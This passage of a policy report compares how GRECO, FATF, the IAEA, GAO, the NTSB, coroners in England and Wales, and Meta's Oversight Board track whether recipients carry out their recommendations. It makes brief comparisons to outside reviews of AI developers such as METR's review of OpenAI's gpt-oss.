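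| Law enforcement | 37.4% | 33.6% | 29.0% | 77.2% |
| All of the fifth round | 29.7% | 36.9% | 33.3% | No combined figure |

The fourth round has better rates partly because it began in 2012, five years before the fifth. The fifth round's rates rose in 2025, but the 2024 figures cover 21 states and the 2025 figures cover 32, so the rates could have risen because the new states did well or because the original ones improved.

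A combined rate of full and partial implementation can be high even when few recommendations have been fully implemented. Romania's combined rate was 92%, but it had fully implemented only two of 26 recommendations and partly implemented 22, according to the Council of Europe's *New GRECO report on Romania's progress in anti-corruption measures for central government*. Wahl (2026) reports in *GRECO's Recent Compliance Reports* that Portugal partly implemented 18 of 28 recommendations and took no sufficient action on the other ten, which gives it a combined rate of 64% with none fully implemented.

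Partial implementation may be a stage on the way to completion. Romania had passed a law on the conduct of ministers but still needed guidelines, training, monitoring and enforcement, all of which take time. But according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Group of States against Corruption (GRECO): released the 2025 General Activity Report*, most of the fourth-round procedures in the 2025 report had lasted between nine and 13 years.

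GRECO has changed the procedure for its sixth round, on local and regional government. A state that has not finished carrying out its recommendations will report three times at intervals of 18 months or more, and GRECO will then close the case with a concluding statement. If everyone keeps to the deadlines, this should take about six years. The new rules have no two-thirds threshold and don't send states with poor results to the special procedure. GRECO will still grade every recommendation, so the public can see which states did badly. But a government willing to accept that publicity can wait for the procedure to end.

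### Laws and results in FATF's ratings

A state could satisfy GRECO by passing a good law that officials then ignore, although GRECO does try to look at practice. FATF addresses this problem by rating laws and results separately. Unlike GRECO's recommendations, FATF's 40 "Recommendations" are standing rules that apply to every country. Evaluators then recommend specific actions to countries that fall short.

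Experts from several governments carry out each evaluation, using the ratings described in FATF (2022). They rate the country's "technical compliance" (having the necessary laws, regulations and institutions) with each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The experts also rate its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 goals, such as detecting and punishing money laundering. The country has to demonstrate that its system achieves these goals given the risks it faces.

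FATF's overview covers 120 of the 205 jurisdictions that had agreed to evaluation, and counts the top two ratings on each scale as satisfactory:

| Group | Satisfactory laws and institutions | Satisfactory effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of FATF's regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All | 76% | 21% |

FATF writes that 76% of countries have satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations. Based on the note to its chart, this figure appears to be an average across the ratings, not the share of countries that met all 40. An average of 76% could include many countries that failed several important Recommendations.

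The gap is especially large for rules for identifying a company's real owners, which are meant to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. About half of the countries (52%) had adequate laws, but only 9% were substantially effective. Once a law requires companies to name their owners, someone still has to check the names and punish companies that lie.

Part of the overall gap comes from the way FATF collected the figures. It updated the ratings for laws when countries improved them after their evaluations, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, for example, the updates raised the share of countries with satisfactory ratings from 51% to 75%. Some countries presumably became more effective after their evaluations too, but the overview doesn't include those improvements.

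For assessing risk, the gap between law and effectiveness disappears among FATF's own members. When they were evaluated, 76% had satisfactory legal arrangements and 82% were effective at understanding and responding to their risks. Among the regional bodies' members, the figures were 42% and 19%. So effectiveness doesn't always lag behind the law, and the updates don't fully explain the gap among poorer performers.

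Countries also prepared for the evaluators. In a sample of 59, more than 90% had assessed their risks by the time of the visit, but nearly two-thirds had finished doing so within the previous year. FATF notes that governments often had no time to act on the findings. It also criticizes countries for taking a "tick box" approach to laws without focusing on results. An evaluation can clearly prompt a government to produce a document on time, which has some value, but the effectiveness ratings show that governments had often done little more.

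Newer results from Europe fit the same pattern. eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022* reports that members of MONEYVAL, the FATF-style body for European countries outside FATF, were still only moderately effective on average. They did well on some legal requirements but poorly on supervising banks, convicting money launderers and confiscating their money.

FATF follows up every evaluation, and countries with worse results report more often. It may also review a country for public listing over, for instance, 20 or more unsatisfactory ratings for its laws, or low effectiveness on six of the 11 goals. A country that prevents timely publication of its results can face the same review, so Belarus's treatment of GRECO would have been riskier under FATF. To leave the list, a country has to complete all or nearly all of an action plan, a much stricter standard than GRECO's two-thirds. FATF had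 publicly identified over 80 jurisdictions by 2022, and over 60 had made the changes and left the list, although some might have reformed without being listed.

For its next round, FATF also plans to evaluate countries more often and to shift the focus of its follow-up to specific actions for improving results. This should make it harder for a country to improve its record mainly by passing laws.

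### Return visits to nuclear plants

The IAEA has the highest reported rate of the four. It began its Operational Safety Review Team missions in 1982, and a follow-up visit has been standard since 1989 (IAEA, 2020). At a government's request, a team of international experts compares a plant's operations with IAEA safety standards and makes recommendations and suggestions. About 18 months later, experts return and classify each issue as resolved, progressing satisfactorily or making insufficient progress.

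The IAEA analysed 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that plants had resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of the issues. Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant had done so for all of its issues by June 2014, about 18 months after its review (NS Energy, 2014). For example, it had developed written procedures for assessing workers' radiation doses from neutrons.

This is better evidence than a self-report because the experts go back to the plant. The Human Rights Committee grades states mainly from documents. But the 95% combines finished work with work in progress, and the IAEA's analysis gives no separate rates. The figure would be the same if plants had resolved half of the issues and were working on nearly all the rest.

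The plants are also unusually willing to be reviewed. Governments request the missions, and the IAEA and the plant agree beforehand on which areas the team will assess. The missions are not regulatory inspections, and the team doesn't try to judge the plant's overall safety performance. A plant whose managers expect embarrassing results could avoid the review or leave a weak department out of it. OpenAI's limits on METR's gpt-oss review had a similar effect.

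Plants also generally invite the follow-up mission themselves, which is another possible source of selection bias. The 35 follow-ups over seven years average five a year, while the IAEA says it conducts six to eight missions a year. The comparison is inexact because a follow-up comes later than the mission it checks, but it suggests that some plants had no follow-up in the sample. If those plants had done the least, the true rate is lower than 95%.

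The reviews may still be effective. The manager of Romania's Cernavoda plant said that the plant had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the recommendations, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only a good grade. Nuclear operators also have strong reasons of their own to prevent accidents. But the IAEA treats the high rate as proof that its missions are effective, when conscientious hosts could equally explain it.

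### Checking, wording and willingness

In the three systems that publish a breakdown, the rate falls by more than half under a stricter definition of success:

| System | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review, 2014 | 48% fully or partly implemented | 18% fully implemented |
| GRECO's fifth round, end of 2024 | 67% fully or partly implemented | 30% fully implemented |
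| FATF, 2022 | 76% satisfactory laws | 21% satisfactory effectiveness |
| IAEA, 2012–2018 | Over 95% resolved or progressing | Not given |

The broad rates rise as the checking gets closer, from UPR Info's questionnaires to the IAEA's visits. Closer checking may lead recipients to do more, since managers who expect experts to return have a reason to finish the work. But for the same amount of work, it should lower the rate, because a visitor can detect an exaggerated claim. The systems also differ in their recipients, their recommendations and the time they allow, so the four rates aren't enough to separate these effects.

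Comparisons within one system are more useful. GRECO applies the same grades and procedure to each group in its fourth round, but states had fully implemented 70% of the recommendations about prosecutors and only 47% of those about members of parliament. They had also done better on law enforcement than on central governments. Differences in checking are unlikely to explain these gaps. Members of parliament usually have to vote for the rules that would restrict their own gifts and outside jobs, and ministers decide whether to publish their own meetings with lobbyists. Neither group has much to lose when a government imposes similar rules on prosecutors or the police. Reluctance seems a large part of the explanation, though the recommendations to politicians may also have been harder to carry out.

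The nuclear reviews suggest a refinement to McMahon's link between soft wording and acceptance. Kozloduy carried out a specific request, "Write a procedure for assessing neutron doses." Plant managers can do such things within their own budgets, without giving up any power. But specific human rights recommendations often require a government to release prisoners, repeal laws it finds useful or prosecute its own officials. Governments may therefore resist specific recommendations mainly because of the sacrifices involved, and prefer vague ones because they leave room to avoid those sacrifices.

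The record on gpt-oss fits this explanation. METR asked for refusal rates and for clear "High" capability criteria, and the two requests were equally specific. OpenAI met the first, which took little effort, but only partly met the second, which would have let outsiders see when a model had crossed the threshold.

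## Tracking by auditors, accident investigators and coroners

In the United States, federal auditors and accident investigators keep a file on each recommendation they make until they decide to close it, whereas governments that review one another return to a recommendation every few years, if at all. A recipient can report that it has finished, but the recommendation stays open until the auditor or investigator agrees. Coroners in England and Wales have a legal right to a reply when they warn of a danger, but no one, including the coroner, is responsible for deciding whether the recipient did what it promised.

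### What GAO checks before closing a recommendation

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and made 1,173 new recommendations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The head of an agency has 180 days to tell Congress and GAO in writing what the agency has done or plans to do, according to the statute on govinfo. The deadline was 60 days, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, until Congress extended it in the *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019). The act also makes agencies report on outstanding recommendations when they request their annual budgets. Agencies can still refuse to carry out a recommendation. When the deadline was still 60 days, GAO wrote in a letter that the law "does not require agencies to comply with GAO recommendations", only to report on them.

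GAO classifies each recommendation as open, closed as implemented, or closed as not implemented. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, before staff can close a recommendation as implemented, they must verify the actions an agency reports and document what they found. They may interview officials, obtain documents, search the agency's databases or ask its inspector general, the agency's own watchdog. A senior executive and GAO's quality assurance office then review the decision.

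In October 2021, for example, GAO recommended that the Department of Labor assess the risk of fraud in unemployment insurance. GAO later confirmed that the department had rated the likelihood and impact of different frauds, decided how much risk to tolerate, reviewed its existing controls and documented the results. A training day on fraud would not have met any of these four conditions, though even a good risk assessment doesn't stop fraud by itself.

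GAO tracks effects separately. Before it claims that its work saved money or improved a service, its staff must document that the work caused the change, and an independent colleague checks the facts. GAO can look for evidence of this in an agency's records, whereas the Belfer Center had to rely on AI companies to credit outside findings publicly. However, GAO has an obvious interest in finding that its work caused the change.

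GAO's main implementation rate excludes partial implementation, but this makes little difference in one area of its work. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports on 2,148 items about duplication and cost savings, directed to agencies and Congress since 2011. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had fully addressed 72% of the items and partly addressed another 5%. In GRECO's fifth round, by contrast, counting partial implementation more than doubled the rate. Age can't fully explain the difference. Some of GAO's items are 15 years old, so agencies have had time to finish, but states have still only partly implemented many recommendations from GRECO's fourth round, which is almost as old. GAO may also ask for narrower changes, which an agency is less likely to leave half done.

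### The four-year rate that became a five-year rate

According to GAO's *Performance*, the latest implementation rate is 78%, which is the share of recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2021 that agencies had implemented by the end of fiscal year 2026. The 1,173 new recommendations won't affect the rate until 2031.

GAO used a four-year window until 2024. It added a year because its historical data showed that agencies kept working on old recommendations, which raised the projected rate from 70% after four years to 74% after five. Because of this change, GAO's published rates of 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025 both describe recommendations made in fiscal year 2020, counted a year apart. The increase therefore does not show that agencies became more cooperative.

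Some recommendations take more than five years to carry out. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve people with student loans, and the Department of Education introduced them in October 2024. The White House budget office took from October 2014 to January 2025 to add tax breaks to a public inventory of federal programmes. GAO considers both changes successes, but they came too late to be included in the annual implementation rate.

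A long window is reasonable for agencies, which may need a new regulation, money from Congress or the cooperation of other agencies. The programme will usually still exist when GAO checks on it again. AI models rarely last that long. A four-year rate published at the end of 2026 would cover advice about the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If OpenAI had ignored the advice, people would find out long after they could use the information. Recommendations about the company itself stay relevant for longer, but a checker would still want an answer much sooner.

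GAO also uses the rate to measure its own performance, with a target of 80%, which gives it a reason to count recommendations as implemented too readily or to make easy ones. GAO missed the target in both 2025 and 2026, when it could have met it by relabelling a few percent of the recommendations, which is some evidence that it doesn't count them too readily. The switch to five years raised the rate, but GAO disclosed the change and its likely effect.

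Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO During Its Leadership Transition* reports that Congress ordered a pilot in 2024 to set time frames for new recommendations, and suggests that lawmakers ask what became of it. A due date for each recommendation would show readers whether an agency is late or still on schedule, which an average over five years cannot show.

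### Letters to agency heads

GAO can't order an agency to act, but it can tell the agency's head which recommendations are still open. *Priority Recommendations* says GAO has written to the heads of key departments and agencies since 2015 about the open recommendations it considers most important, such as those that could save large sums or prevent fraud. GAO sent 31 of these letters in fiscal year 2025 and, for the first time, also wrote to the chief financial and information officers of some agencies.

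Each letter counts the recommendations the agency has carried out since an earlier letter. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), for example, does this for the White House budget office. The table shows these counts for four agencies.

| Agency | Earlier count | Priority recommendations then | Implemented since | Latest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | August 2024 | 37 | 11 | GAO, August 2026 |
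| Department of State | April 2025 | 13 | 6 | GAO, September 2026 |
| General Services Administration | May 2025 | 8 | 2 | GAO, July 2026 |
| Internal Revenue Service | September 2025 | 26 | 1 | GAO, June 2026 |

Together the four agencies implemented 20 of 84 priority recommendations, or 24%. This is far below 78%, but the agencies had nine months to two years rather than five years. GAO also chooses priorities from recommendations that are still open, so agencies may already have implemented the easy ones. These figures don't show whether the letters had any effect. Testing that would require comparing these recommendations with similar ones that GAO left out of its letters.

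A fall in the number of open recommendations isn't necessarily progress. The budget office's list had 37 priority recommendations in 2024 and 20 in 2026, but GAO had closed eight as no longer valid, removed the priority label from five others and added seven.

The letters let Congress and the press compare an agency's overall implementation rate with its progress on priority recommendations. NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office* quotes GAO's 2026 letter to NASA. The agency had implemented 72% of its five-year-old recommendations, slightly below the government-wide 77%, but it had implemented no priority recommendations since the previous August, and four were open.

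### The NTSB's labels

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends recommendations to whoever can best prevent another one, including agencies, states and companies. It has made more than 13,000 since 1967. NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines a much finer set of labels than GAO's three:

| Label | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open: await response | Automatically, when it issues the recommendation |
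| Open: response received | The recipient has replied, but the board members have not approved an evaluation |
| Open: acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the NTSB recommended |
| Open: acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something different that would meet the objective |
| Open: unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again |
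| Closed: exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board had envisioned |
| Closed: acceptable action | The recipient did what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed: acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective in another way |
| Closed: unacceptable action | The recipient refused and further discussion would be useless, or it missed the time frame |
| Closed: unacceptable action, no response | The recipient never replied |
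| Closed: reconsidered | The recipient persuaded the board, had already complied, or was the wrong recipient |
| Closed: no longer applicable | Events have removed the reason for the recommendation |
| Closed: superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced it |

The labels distinguish promised work from completed work. A recipient with a good plan gets "acceptable response", but the recommendation stays open until the recipient has carried out the plan, which can take a very long time. *Aviation Recommendations*, a list kept by PHMSA, the federal agency for hazardous materials, includes a January 2008 NTSB recommendation on lithium batteries that is still open with an "acceptable response". The NTSB could have changed the label to "unacceptable" if it thought the agency was too slow, so the label's accuracy depends on how long the board is willing to wait.

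The NTSB's category for alternatives is useful because a recipient often knows its own machinery better than the investigators do. GRECO also accepts alternatives, but it gives them the same grade as full compliance, so readers can't tell which a state chose. The NTSB labels them separately and decides whether each one is good enough.

The NTSB's "Reconsidered" label covers some of the cases that were hardest to classify for AI developers. It applies when a recipient shows that it complied before the NTSB wrote, and the recipient then gets neither credit nor blame. It also applies when a recipient convinces the board that the recommendation wouldn't work. Under this system, the reviewer who asked OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA would have had to say whether OpenAI had a good reason to keep the test.

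The NTSB seems to need less evidence than GAO does to close a recommendation. Under its definition, a recommendation can close as "acceptable action" when the recipient's response indicates that the action is complete. The board judges the response, and its staff may ask for more, but the definition doesn't require an inspection or a later check that the change has lasted. CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* describes a later check at the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents and uses similar labels. The CSB periodically surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to find out whether they still follow them. An AI developer can undo a change with the next version of a model, so a later check might be even more useful for AI recommendations.

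A small group of closures shows how the labels affect a success rate. NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations connected with its list of most wanted safety improvements. It closed four with acceptable action, one with an acceptable alternative, one with action that exceeded the recommendation and one with unacceptable action. It replaced the eighth with a newer recommendation. The success rate is six out of eight (75%), or six out of seven (86%) without the replaced one. These eight don't represent the NTSB's whole record. Neither rate includes recommendations that were still open, so even a 20-year delay wouldn't lower the success rate until the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

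Replacing a recommendation can also hide a delay. The eighth recommendation dated from 2004, and its 2019 replacement was still open. Anyone looking only at the age of open recommendations would have considered the replacement new in 2019, when the NTSB had already been waiting about 15 years.

### Positive train control

By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department intends to adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for what the department will adopt and reasons for what it refuses. Many other recipients, such as manufacturers, have no comparable duty. The 90-day deadline applies only to the reply. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says carrying out a recommendation usually takes several years.

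Automatic train control took half a century to put in place. In August 1969, two trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The NTSB then asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether it could require technology that would stop a train if the crew failed to. The modern version, known as positive train control, can also slow a train that takes a curve too fast. The NTSB kept recommending the technology after later accidents and put it on its first most wanted list in 1990. The railways objected to the cost, and regulators did not require it nationally.

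On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, requiring positive train control on many main lines by the end of 2015. The railways were not ready, so Congress extended the deadline to 2018 and allowed some of them until 2020. They finished installing the system in December 2020, more than 51 years after the Darien collision.

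The NTSB kept recommending the technology throughout that time and had a well-developed proposal ready when Congress wanted one. But its recommendations alone were not enough, and the technology became compulsory only after a disaster changed the politics. Even then, the deadline in the law had to be extended twice.

Cheaper changes can be made much faster. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes the crash of a DHC-3 Otter, a small aircraft often used as a seaplane, near Mutiny Bay in Washington State in September 2022. The NTSB reports that its recommendations have since strengthened the aircraft's maintenance procedures. The NTSB chose this example to illustrate successful recommendations, so it is weak evidence of the usual speed. Still, changing how mechanics maintain one type of aircraft is a far smaller job than fitting a new control system to a national railway.

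### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner thinks someone should act, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to write to whoever has the power to do so. These letters are called reports to prevent future deaths. The recipient may be a hospital, a prison, a minister or a private company, and it has 56 days to reply unless the coroner allows more time. It must describe the action it has taken or proposes to take, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes none.

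Many of these reports are closer to findings than to recommendations. Under the Chief Coroner's guidance, coroners should explain their concern and call for action, but leave the choice of action to the recipient. This is sensible, since a coroner is not an expert in running a hospital. But the recipient then largely defines its own task, and there may be no specific change to check later.

In October 2022, Andrew Walker, the coroner who investigated the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, sent such a report to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government. Russell had seen large amounts of material about self-harm online, and Walker's concerns included the lack of age checks and the use of algorithms to recommend content to children. The companies had until 8 December to respond, but a company could meet its legal duty by explaining why it would not change anything. Parliament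 later set binding rules in the Online Safety Act 2023, which it was already considering as a bill when Walker sent his report.

As far as the public can tell, recipients don't reliably meet even the duty to reply. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, collects coroners' reports and the replies to them from the judiciary's website. France, Richards and colleagues used this material in *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (2023), which covers July 2013 to February 2022. They identified 704 reports involving medicines and expected 1,245 replies, of which 630 (51%) were not on the website.

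Some of the 630 replies missing from the website may still have reached a coroner, but families and other hospitals couldn't read them. The remaining 49% is an answer rate, so a hospital that had already changed its prescribing system counts the same as one that promised to review a policy or one that declined to act.

Nobody is responsible for finding out whether the hospital kept its promise. The coroner's work on the death is over, and the Chief Coroner's office publishes reports and replies but doesn't audit hospitals. A regulator may take up a coroner's concerns during an inspection, but the coroner can't require it to. Another coroner may discover that the hospital broke its promise, but only after another person has died from the same cause.

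### Deadlines for replies

All three systems set a deadline for some or all replies, and none lets the issuing body compel action:

| | GAO | NTSB | Coroners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reply | 180 days | 90 days for the Secretary of Transportation | 56 days |
| Publication | Public database with the status of open recommendations | Public database with a status for each recommendation | Reports and many replies on the judiciary's website |
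| Who closes it | GAO | The board | Nobody |
| Evidence for closure | Documents, interviews or data, with two reviews | The recipient's response, as judged by the board | None |
| Power to compel action | None | None | None |

Coroners set the shortest deadline for replies, 56 days, but have the weakest follow-up. The short deadline may encourage vague replies, since a hospital trust can promise a review in that time much more easily than it can replace a computer system. The NTSB and GAO can accept a plan as a first answer because they intend to ask again. Audit offices that rely on agencies' own statements have follow-up closer to that of coroners, even when they publish an implementation rate.

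The systems differ most in who will act on a bad result. GAO reports to Congress, which controls the budgets of the agencies that receive GAO's recommendations. Congress can also write the NTSB's unimplemented recommendations into law, as it did with positive train control. A coroner depends on a minister, regulator or journalist reading the report. METR went further than a coroner by judging OpenAI's answers, but it also depended on someone with more power to act on its verdict.

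## Recipients' own accounts compared with outside checks

Like a coroner, Meta's Oversight Board gets a reply to each recommendation within a fixed time. But the Board also judges what Meta did, and Meta publishes its own label for how it responded to the same recommendation. The Board has made more than 300 recommendations since 2021, so outsiders can compare Meta's account with the Board's in more cases than any AI developer's record yet allows.

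Meta created the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it funds the Board through a trust. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post. It can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems. Meta may refuse a recommendation, but it has to answer publicly within 60 days.

### Two sets of labels

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a table last updated in August 2026, gives every recommendation two labels. One describes Meta's response: implementing fully, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work Meta already does, or no further action. The other lists the status as in progress, complete, or no further updates.

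In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta had agreed. Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, in *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper on the Board's tracking work, explain that the Board couldn't tell how much Meta had actually done or whether it had misread the recommendation. In July 2021 the Board set up a committee to find out. Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists the resulting labels, most of which depend on whether Meta has published evidence. The two schemes match up roughly as follows:

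| Situation | Meta's labels | The Board's label |
|---|---|---|
| Meta did the work and published proof | Implementing fully; complete | Implementation demonstrated |
| Meta did a central part and published proof | Implementing in part; complete | Partial implementation demonstrated |
| Meta says it did the work but published no proof | Implementing fully or in part; complete | Reported but not demonstrated |
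| Meta says it was doing this anyway, without proof | Work Meta already does; no further updates | Reported but not demonstrated |
| Meta is still working on it or studying it | Implementing or assessing feasibility; in progress | Usually "progress reported" |
| Meta refuses | No further action; no further updates | Declined |
| Meta answers a different request | No separate label | Omitted or reframed |

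Meta calls a recommendation "complete" when it has finished full or partial implementation "in line with our response to the board's recommendation", so it judges completion against its own reply. If the Board asks for three things and Meta agrees to one, Meta can do that one and call the recommendation complete.

Neither Meta's scheme nor the Board's deals well with recommendations that Meta says it already follows. Meta gives these the same final status as the ones it refuses. The Board groups them with changes that Meta says it made but hasn't proved, so a reader can't tell from the Board's label whether Meta claims to have changed anything.

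The Board also rates Meta's replies separately from its actions. A reply is "comprehensive" if it addresses every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits to action. Shiffman and colleagues found that 53% of first replies were only "somewhat comprehensive" because they had no timeline. Meta got the top rating for its reply about publishing its list of "dangerous" organisations and individuals, even though it then declined to publish the list.

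### Eighty per cent or nineteen

Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the latest totals under the Board's labels, as of 18 August 2025:

| The Board's label | Recommendations | Share of all 317 | Change since the previous annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation demonstrated | 60 | 19% | +15 |
| Partial implementation demonstrated | 47 | 15% | +17 |
| Progress reported | 89 | 28% | +8 |
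| Reported done or already done, without published proof | 47 | 15% | +5 |
| Declined after feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% | −3 |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | +2 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% | +10 |

These add up to 315, and the other two recommendations were presumably awaiting a first reply. Meta had provably carried out 19% of the recommendations in full, or 34% including those it had carried out in part.

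Meta's own headline figure is much higher. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the closest in date to the Board's table, gave 81% of 309 recommendations. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave 80% of the 326 that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. Both figures count recommendations that Meta had committed to implementing or to "exploring the feasibility of implementing", so a recommendation can be counted before Meta has decided whether it is feasible.

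Meta used the same labels for another outside review. Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025) covers 21 recommendations from BSR, a consultancy that reviewed how Meta had moderated posts about the conflict. In 2022 Meta committed to implement ten of them, partly implement four and assess the feasibility of six, and it declined one. The formula behind Meta's headline figure would give these responses a rate of 95% before Meta had done any of the work.

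The Board's headline figure isn't strict either. Its report says that 74% of the recommendations "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". (The first four rows of the table add up to 77%, and the report doesn't explain the difference.) The co-chairs write that their method requires proof from Meta, but the 74% includes 47 recommendations without published proof and 89 that Meta hasn't finished. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* left out these qualifications and reported that Meta had "implemented about 75% of them".

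A fairer test of Meta's honesty is the share of its claims that the Board confirmed. If we treat the 107 proven cases and the 47 unproven ones as everything Meta says it has done or already does, the Board confirmed 69% at least in part and 39% in full. The percentages given by Shiffman and colleagues imply that these shares were 59% and 37% in December 2023. The unproven claims aren't necessarily false, since the Board's label means only that Meta hasn't published the evidence.

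Most of the recent improvement is in partial implementation. Shiffman and colleagues calculated that Meta had provably carried out 26% of closed recommendations in full and 15% in part. The same calculation for August 2025 gives 27% in full and 21% in part.

### Appeals that nobody may read

Meta and the Oversight Board recorded almost opposite outcomes for one early recommendation. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted pictures on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms, and an automated system removed the post for nudity. The Board recommended, among other things, that users be able to appeal automated decisions under the nudity policy "to human review". Meta's table labels the recommendation "implementing fully" and "complete", but a tracker the Board produced for its 2022 annual report lists it as declined by Meta after a feasibility assessment.

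Meta's label is more recent than the Board's assessment, so the company may have changed its system since then. Another possible explanation is that Meta closes some appeals automatically, without review. The Board later asked Meta to revise how it does this, in a case about Iranian protest slogans. In January 2026 Meta was answering a further recommendation, in which the Board worried about more appeals "being auto-closed". If this also happens to appeals about nudity, a user can file an appeal that no person reads.

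Meta could call that full implementation because the user can appeal, but the Board asked for human review, which seems to require a person to look at the post. The percentage of these appeals that a person reviewed would largely settle the question. The Board asked for a similar figure for another recommendation, on restoring human review after the pandemic, and in 2024 Shiffman and colleagues still listed that recommendation among those without evidence.

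### Complete without passing the test

The Board has tried to prevent such disputes by stating in advance what evidence it will accept. Meta's detailed report for the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations and marks 21 complete, including eight about transparency. For four of those eight, the report quotes the Board's test beside Meta's explanation. Meta does not claim in any of the four explanations that it passed the test.

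Two of the four concern CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts until Meta replaced it with the Meta Content Library. The Board recommended that Meta give former CrowdTangle users access to the library within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of the former users and their waiting times, showing that at least 75% had waited three weeks or less. Meta built a new application portal and published a guide with approximate review times, but declined to share the list for privacy reasons. It changed the recommendation's label from "assessing feasibility" to "implementing in part" and closed the recommendation.

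Privacy is a reasonable objection to handing over names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them. Because it didn't, the Board knows that Meta improved the application process but not how long applicants waited.

The Board also wanted a survey in which at least 75% of a representative sample of users said they could reasonably continue their research with the new library. Meta replied that it collected feedback and kept a public list of changes to the product. It described the recommendation as partially implemented and said it would provide no further updates. Many changes may have been useful, but we can't tell from a company's list of its own improvements whether researchers find the product good enough.

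### When the Board is more generous than Meta

Meta sometimes gives itself a lower rating than the Board does. For at least eight early recommendations, Meta uses the label "implementing in part" in its table, while the Board records in its tracker that Meta demonstrated implementation, without the word "partial". Meta chose some of these labels when it first replied and may then have done more than it promised. The Board may also have been too lenient.

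Leniency seems the better explanation in a case about Indigenous art. Meta had wrongly removed as hate speech a picture of a wampum belt made in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a residential school for Indigenous children. The Board recommended that Meta measure how accurately its moderators handle exceptions to the hate speech rules, such as art about human rights violations, and whether a moderator's location affects accuracy.

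Meta objected that it had no ready sample of such posts and that experts would have to label a large number by hand. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it gave the Board a figure for the precision of its hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it described as "consistently very high". Shiffman and colleagues write that the figure gives no information about the exceptions, and that Meta had reframed the recommendation. The Board's tracker still lists the recommendation as demonstrated. "Reframed" would fit better under the Board's own definitions, and Meta itself claimed only partial implementation.

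The Board has some reason to be generous when judging implementation, because Meta funds it and a high implementation rate makes it look effective. GAO has a similar interest in the success of its recommendations, but it requires two internal reviews before closing one. The Board can also be frank about failure. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* quotes the Board's five-year review, which mentions "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize".

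The Board can sometimes check a claim without Meta's help. In the Iranian case, the Board recommended that Meta stop removing a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that protesters also use to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta said it had done so but supplied no data. The Board's researchers searched CrowdTangle and found almost 30% more posts with the slogan on Instagram after the decision, but no significant difference on Facebook. The Instagram result supports Meta's claim, though the increase could also have come from people using the slogan more often.

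The Board later used the Meta Content Library in the same way. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" (often translated as "martyr"), daily posts containing the word rose by 19.5% in a sample of widely viewed posts. These checks work only for changes that affect many public posts, so they couldn't be used to find out how Meta trains its moderators.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

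In 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number of profiles, pages and accounts it restricts, broken down by region and country. Meta marked this complete in its report for late 2025, and pointed to the transparency reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to publish. Those reports cover only the EU's member states, so someone in Brazil or India would still not have the same figures for their country.

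The act also has its own system of recommendations. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor tests whether the company meets its obligations under the act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must make "operational recommendations" on how to comply and suggest a time frame.

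The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report describing what it will do. If it won't carry out a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit.

The implementation report is also a self-assessment, and after only a month it will consist largely of plans. But the company's claim to have carried out a recommendation isn't final, because an auditor must test the same obligations the following year. The European Commission can also investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act. Meta faces no comparable risk when it tells the Oversight Board that it has carried out a recommendation.

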